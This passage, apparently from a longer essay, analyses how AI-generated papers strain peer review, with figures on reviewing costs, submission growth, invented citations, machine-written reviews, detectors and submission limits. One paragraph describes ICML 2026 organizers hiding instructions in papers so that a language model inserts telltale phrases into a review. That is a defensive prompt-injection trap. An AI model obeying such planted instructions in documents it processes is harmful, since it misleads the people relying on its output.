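More matches cannot replace these tests. Suppose the invented study of a training course, with the dropouts missing from its data, competes against a paper that has complete data and correctly finds no effect. The judge may prefer the flawed study every time, even when instructed to respect null results. Each win raises the study's estimated quality and reduces the uncertainty of that estimate, so the study climbs the ranking. That uncertainty accounts for luck in the matches but not for the judge's consistent mistakes. A high rank is therefore good evidence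 that this judge prefers the paper to most of the others, but not that the course affects wages.

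## The cost of human review as submissions grow

Only human experts can show whether an automated reviewer or a tournament judge deserves trust, and most of them review papers without pay. The time it took people to write papers used to limit the supply. Kat Boboris (2026) argues in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that AI tools have removed this limit. She writes for arXiv, the largest preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review.

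### What it costs to write a paper and to judge one

The first public run of FARS cost about $186,000 in processor and model fees, or about $1,120 for each of its 166 papers, and it finished a paper every 2.5 hours on average. Getting the papers reviewed was harder. Tang and colleagues received 583 applications from volunteers, chose 88 experienced reviewers and asked each for five to ten reviews, but only 55 submitted any. They wrote 282 usable reviews, 57% of the 498 needed to give every paper three.

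The labour needed for all 498 depends on how long a review takes. Leike estimated 12 hours for four NeurIPS reviews, or three hours each, but FARS reviewers also had to check code and logs, so the table includes longer times. Chen and colleagues used the $150 hourly rate for human researchers. The $50 rate is an assumption, included because most of the volunteers were PhD students.

| Hours per review | Hours for 498 reviews | Cost per paper at $50 an hour | Cost per paper at $150 an hour |
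|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,494 | $450 | $1,350 |
| 6 | 2,988 | $900 | $2,700 |
| 12 | 5,976 | $1,800 | $5,400 |

Even at three hours per review, people would need more than three times as long to judge the papers as FARS took to write them. If FARS ran day and night, about 15 full-time reviewers would be needed to keep up. Judging a FARS paper costs from less than half to several times as much as writing it. For the $9 papers in the study by Zhang and colleagues, three quick reviews by students would cost 50 times as much as the paper.

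Unlike AI-generated papers, human-written papers take longer to write than to review. Leike estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write. Reviewing already took a large amount of unpaid time before research agents existed. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021) estimated in *A billion-dollar donation* that researchers worldwide spent over 100 million hours on it in 2020.

### How fast submissions have grown

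NeurIPS has published its own submission totals, and *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) gives the totals for AAAI. The figure for ICLR 2027 is less certain. It comes from a social media post in which Hiemstra (2026) shared a claim that the conference had received more submissions than in all previous years combined. The count may include papers that the organizers later removed.

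| | Earlier submissions | Later submissions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 2.3 times in five years |
| AAAI | About half the later number (2025) | Nearly 29,000 (2026) | About 2 times in one year |
| ICLR | 19,525 (2026) | About 60,000 (2027, unconfirmed) | About 3 times in one year |
| arXiv, September only | 20,569 (2024) | 40,363 (2026) | 2 times in two years |

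The number of reviewers has grown too. AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people in a year, and NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025, slightly more than one per submission. Conferences recruit so many reviewers partly by requiring authors to review. ICLR says in its policy statement for 2027 that the real shortage is of experts. A fast-growing field has many more newcomers than people who can recognize common mistakes in experiments or tell whether a finding is new.

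At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. At three hours per review, that is roughly 228,000 hours. If the conference received 60,000 papers and gave each as many reviews as in 2026, it would need about 55,000 reviewers or would have to assign more papers to each reviewer.

### How much of the growth is due to AI

ICLR says much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the work. The NeurIPS figures fit this. Submissions rose about 18% a year from 2020 to 2025, and for most of that time no AI system could carry out a research project.

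The recent change at arXiv is easier to connect with AI. Monthly submissions doubled in the eight years to September 2024, then doubled again in the next two. At the earlier growth rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, about 15,600 fewer than it did. Boboris also reports that submissions per author have risen sharply at open repositories generally. AI tools that save time would explain that rise, and so would stronger competition for jobs, which ICLR mentions as a reason researchers use the tools. More researchers entering the field would not explain it.

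According to The Insider, a Russian news outlet, submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence section rose more than sixfold in two years, while submissions to other sections doubled. This comparison doesn't clearly show whether AI tools or new researchers caused the growth, because AI researchers probably adopted the tools early and their field was also attracting many newcomers.

Software that detects AI-written text gives more direct evidence, but only about the writing. The company Pangram sells a detector that divides a paper into passages and reports the percentage it classifies as AI-generated. NeurIPS organizers used it on samples of submissions to the data sets and evaluations track. The share of papers with at least half their passages flagged rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026. Many of these papers might still have been submitted without AI, but later or in worse English.

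Few of the papers seem to have been generated entirely by AI, at least until recently. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports a similar analysis of ICLR 2026, in which 9% of submissions had more than 50% AI text and very few were fully AI-written. However, detecting AI text does not show who ran the experiments, and these papers date from 2025. AI probably accounts for much of the sudden rise in submissions to arXiv, but these figures cannot show how many of the extra papers were written by research agents.

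### Invented references in accepted papers

GPTZero examined 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them, or about 1%. One paper had 15, and another listed its sources' authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith". Every paper had at least three reviewers. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* notes that GPTZero was using the analysis to promote a citation checker, which gave it a reason to look for a striking result. But anyone can check the findings by looking up the references.

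Invented references also appear in medicine, where the consequences could be worse. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a study of 2.5 million biomedical papers. The study found 2,564 papers with one or two fabricated references and 246 with three or more, or about one paper in 890 in total. The flagged papers included 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines. Journals had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of the flagged papers, none of them because of the references.

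The biomedical rate looks ten times lower than the NeurIPS rate, but the two studies used different methods and covered different periods. Rock-Torcivia reports that the rate of fabricated citations in 2025 was more than 12 times that of 2023, so an average over several years understates the current rate. One of the study's authors also thinks the total is an underestimate.

An invented reference shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers checked that part of the text, but it does not prove that the paper's results are wrong. It is hard to blame the reviewers, because looking up 50 references at a minute each would add almost an hour to a three-hour review, and three reviewers would repeat the same work. Software can do most of these lookups once for everybody. Checking whether a real reference supports the claim it accompanies takes longer, and neither study measured how often real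 references fail to support the claim.

### Reviews written by machines

Reviewers under pressure can also hand the work to a language model. Pangram estimated that about 21% of the 75,800 reviews it examined from ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed signs of AI use, as Miryam Naddaf reported in Nature. A similar test classified nearly all reviews from the 2022 conference, held before chatbots were widely available, as human-written. This suggests that the detector rarely flags human writing, although it may still flag assessments that reviewers write themselves and then have a model rewrite.

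A machine-written review does not supply the independent expert reading the conference asked for, even if it is accurate. It may also be too generous. Verma's team had six OpenAI models review 137 papers submitted to a language conference in 2017, using the conference's guidelines. Four models accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted less than a quarter. The team did not give the models a target acceptance rate, and a reviewer in a hurry probably wouldn't either.

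ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI but required them to disclose it and held them responsible for what they submitted. The organizers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which ones both detectors classified as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs then judged the quality of those reviews. Reviewers who repeatedly write poor reviews lose their place, whatever tools they use. Judging reviews by their quality seems sensible because the harm comes from bad reviews, but it adds to area chairs' work.

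argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* describes how ICML 2026 divided reviewers between two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to consult them but not to delegate the assessment or the writing. The organizers then hid instructions in the papers that would make a model insert telltale phrases into its review. They checked about 800 suspicious reviews by hand and rejected about 500 papers by people who had broken the ban. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that about 2% of authors were caught.

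The trap probably missed many others, since it worked only on reviewers who gave the model the original file. The argmin post predicts that people will look for hidden instructions next time. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) reports a study of 24,661 submissions in which average scores under the two policies differed by 0.002 points. Reviewers may have ignored the ban, or the permitted help may have made little difference. Similar averages also don't show that the reviews were equally good, because a reviewer could give every paper the average score, which would be useless but leave the average unchanged.

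### Disclosure rules and detectors

Most leading journals allow authors to use AI if they disclose it. Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* cites a 2024 study that found 87% of the top 100 scientific journals had guidance on generative AI. The publisher PLOS, for example, requires authors to name the tools, explain how they used them and checked the output, and identify the affected parts of the paper. Disclosure takes honest authors a few minutes, but it does little to reduce the work of reviewers, who still have to check the paper and cannot easily tell whether the disclosure is true.

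The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track required people to write their papers themselves and use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The organizers argued that submitting AI-generated text "externalises the cost of verifying that work" onto reviewers. They rejected 178 of the 969 submissions (18.4%) without review, mostly because of high Pangram scores. The 178 included 22 papers with lower scores whose authors had denied using AI or left the question unanswered.

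Another 123 papers could be saved only if their authors used earlier versions to show that the ideas existed before any AI editing and that people had checked the result. Someone who had kept drafts could do this in an afternoon, but an honest author who had overwritten them might have no defence.

How fair this is depends on how often the detector is wrong. In the audits the organizers cite, Pangram's false positive rate was below 0.1%, which would mean wrongly flagging about one human-written paper in the whole track. The organizers also ran the detector on ten texts edited in permitted ways, and it flagged none. But if a kind of editing triggered the detector 25% of the time, a test of only ten texts would still produce no false alarms about 6% of the time.

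A rejected researcher objected that the detector was uncalibrated and ran it on papers by the track's own chairs. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, these scored between 24% and 69%. The test is limited evidence against the detector, because most rejections required a score of at least 80%, and the organizers had used shorter passages than the default to be cautious. Still, a paper scoring 69% would have failed if its author had declared no AI use.

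### Penalties and limits

Several venues now punish authors for text they evidently did not check. ICLR 2026 rejected papers with invented references, and in May 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for the same offence and for leaving a chatbot's remarks in the text. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that a moderator must flag the paper and a section chair must confirm the evidence, and that authors can appeal. After the ban, a journal or conference must accept an author's papers before arXiv will post them.

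These penalties make authors responsible for work that only they can do with little effort, and a careful author loses nothing. To enforce the penalties, organizers need people to confirm each case. The penalties also don't apply to papers that are merely weak. arXiv received a record number of submissions four months after it announced the bans.

On 1 October arXiv therefore limited everyone to two submissions a month. The Insider reports that rejected papers count towards the limit, because moderators spend time on them too, but a joint paper counts only against its uploader. Five coauthors could still post ten papers a month. A system like FARS, which would write about 290 papers a month, would need 145 people to upload them. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The September submissions had produced almost 9,000 support tickets.

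For its 2027 conference, ICLR limited each author to 20 submissions. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded this number the year before, so the limit can only stop extreme cases. A second rule affects more people. It allows each author only one submission on which no author has the publication record to qualify as a reviewer. At the 2026 conference, about 20% of submissions had no author on the final list of reviewers and other committee members. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers.

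This rule saves reviewers' time but disadvantages newcomers and researchers from other fields, some of whom write excellent papers, as ICLR acknowledges. It also gives them a reason to offer authorship to a qualified reviewer who did no work on the paper. If an author exceeds a limit and does not withdraw enough papers, ICLR removes the excess at random, which takes no reviewer time but may discard the better papers. Submissions apparently tripled despite both rules, though they might have grown even more without them.

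### What developers pay

Google has taken on some of the work of review by giving ICLR 2027 authors free automated comments on their papers before submission. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports survey results from ICML, where the tool was offered earlier. Of the responding authors with experimental results, 31% said the comments had led them to run new experiments, and 35.4% of those with theoretical results said the tool had found a serious gap that took more than an hour to fix.

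Authors reported these improvements themselves, and those who found the tool useful may have been more likely to respond. If the improvements are real, reviewers will spend less time on avoidable mistakes, but they will have no fewer papers to read, and better presentation can make a weak paper take longer to reject. AAAI's AI reviews were also added to the human reviews and did not replace them.

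Conferences for machine-written work, such as Agents4Science, spare ordinary reviewers by leaving more of the burden to developers and automated reviewers. But acceptance there does little to show that a system meets human standards, so developers still turn to unpaid experts for that, as Analemma did for FARS. After OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, one mathematician called even reading through the abstracts a titanic task, according to *« De la pure folie »*.

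A submission fee could make developers pay for the reviewing their papers require. On the assumptions above, a fee of $1,350 would cover three reviews of three hours each at the higher rate. This would slightly more than double the cost of a FARS paper. A company could afford the fee but few students could, so a conference could waive it for each author's first paper or two. The conference would then have to prevent developers from avoiding the fee by spreading their papers among many authors, which is also a problem for arXiv's limit. Paying reviewers would not create more experts, at least in the short run, so most of the money might just move reviewers from one conference to another.
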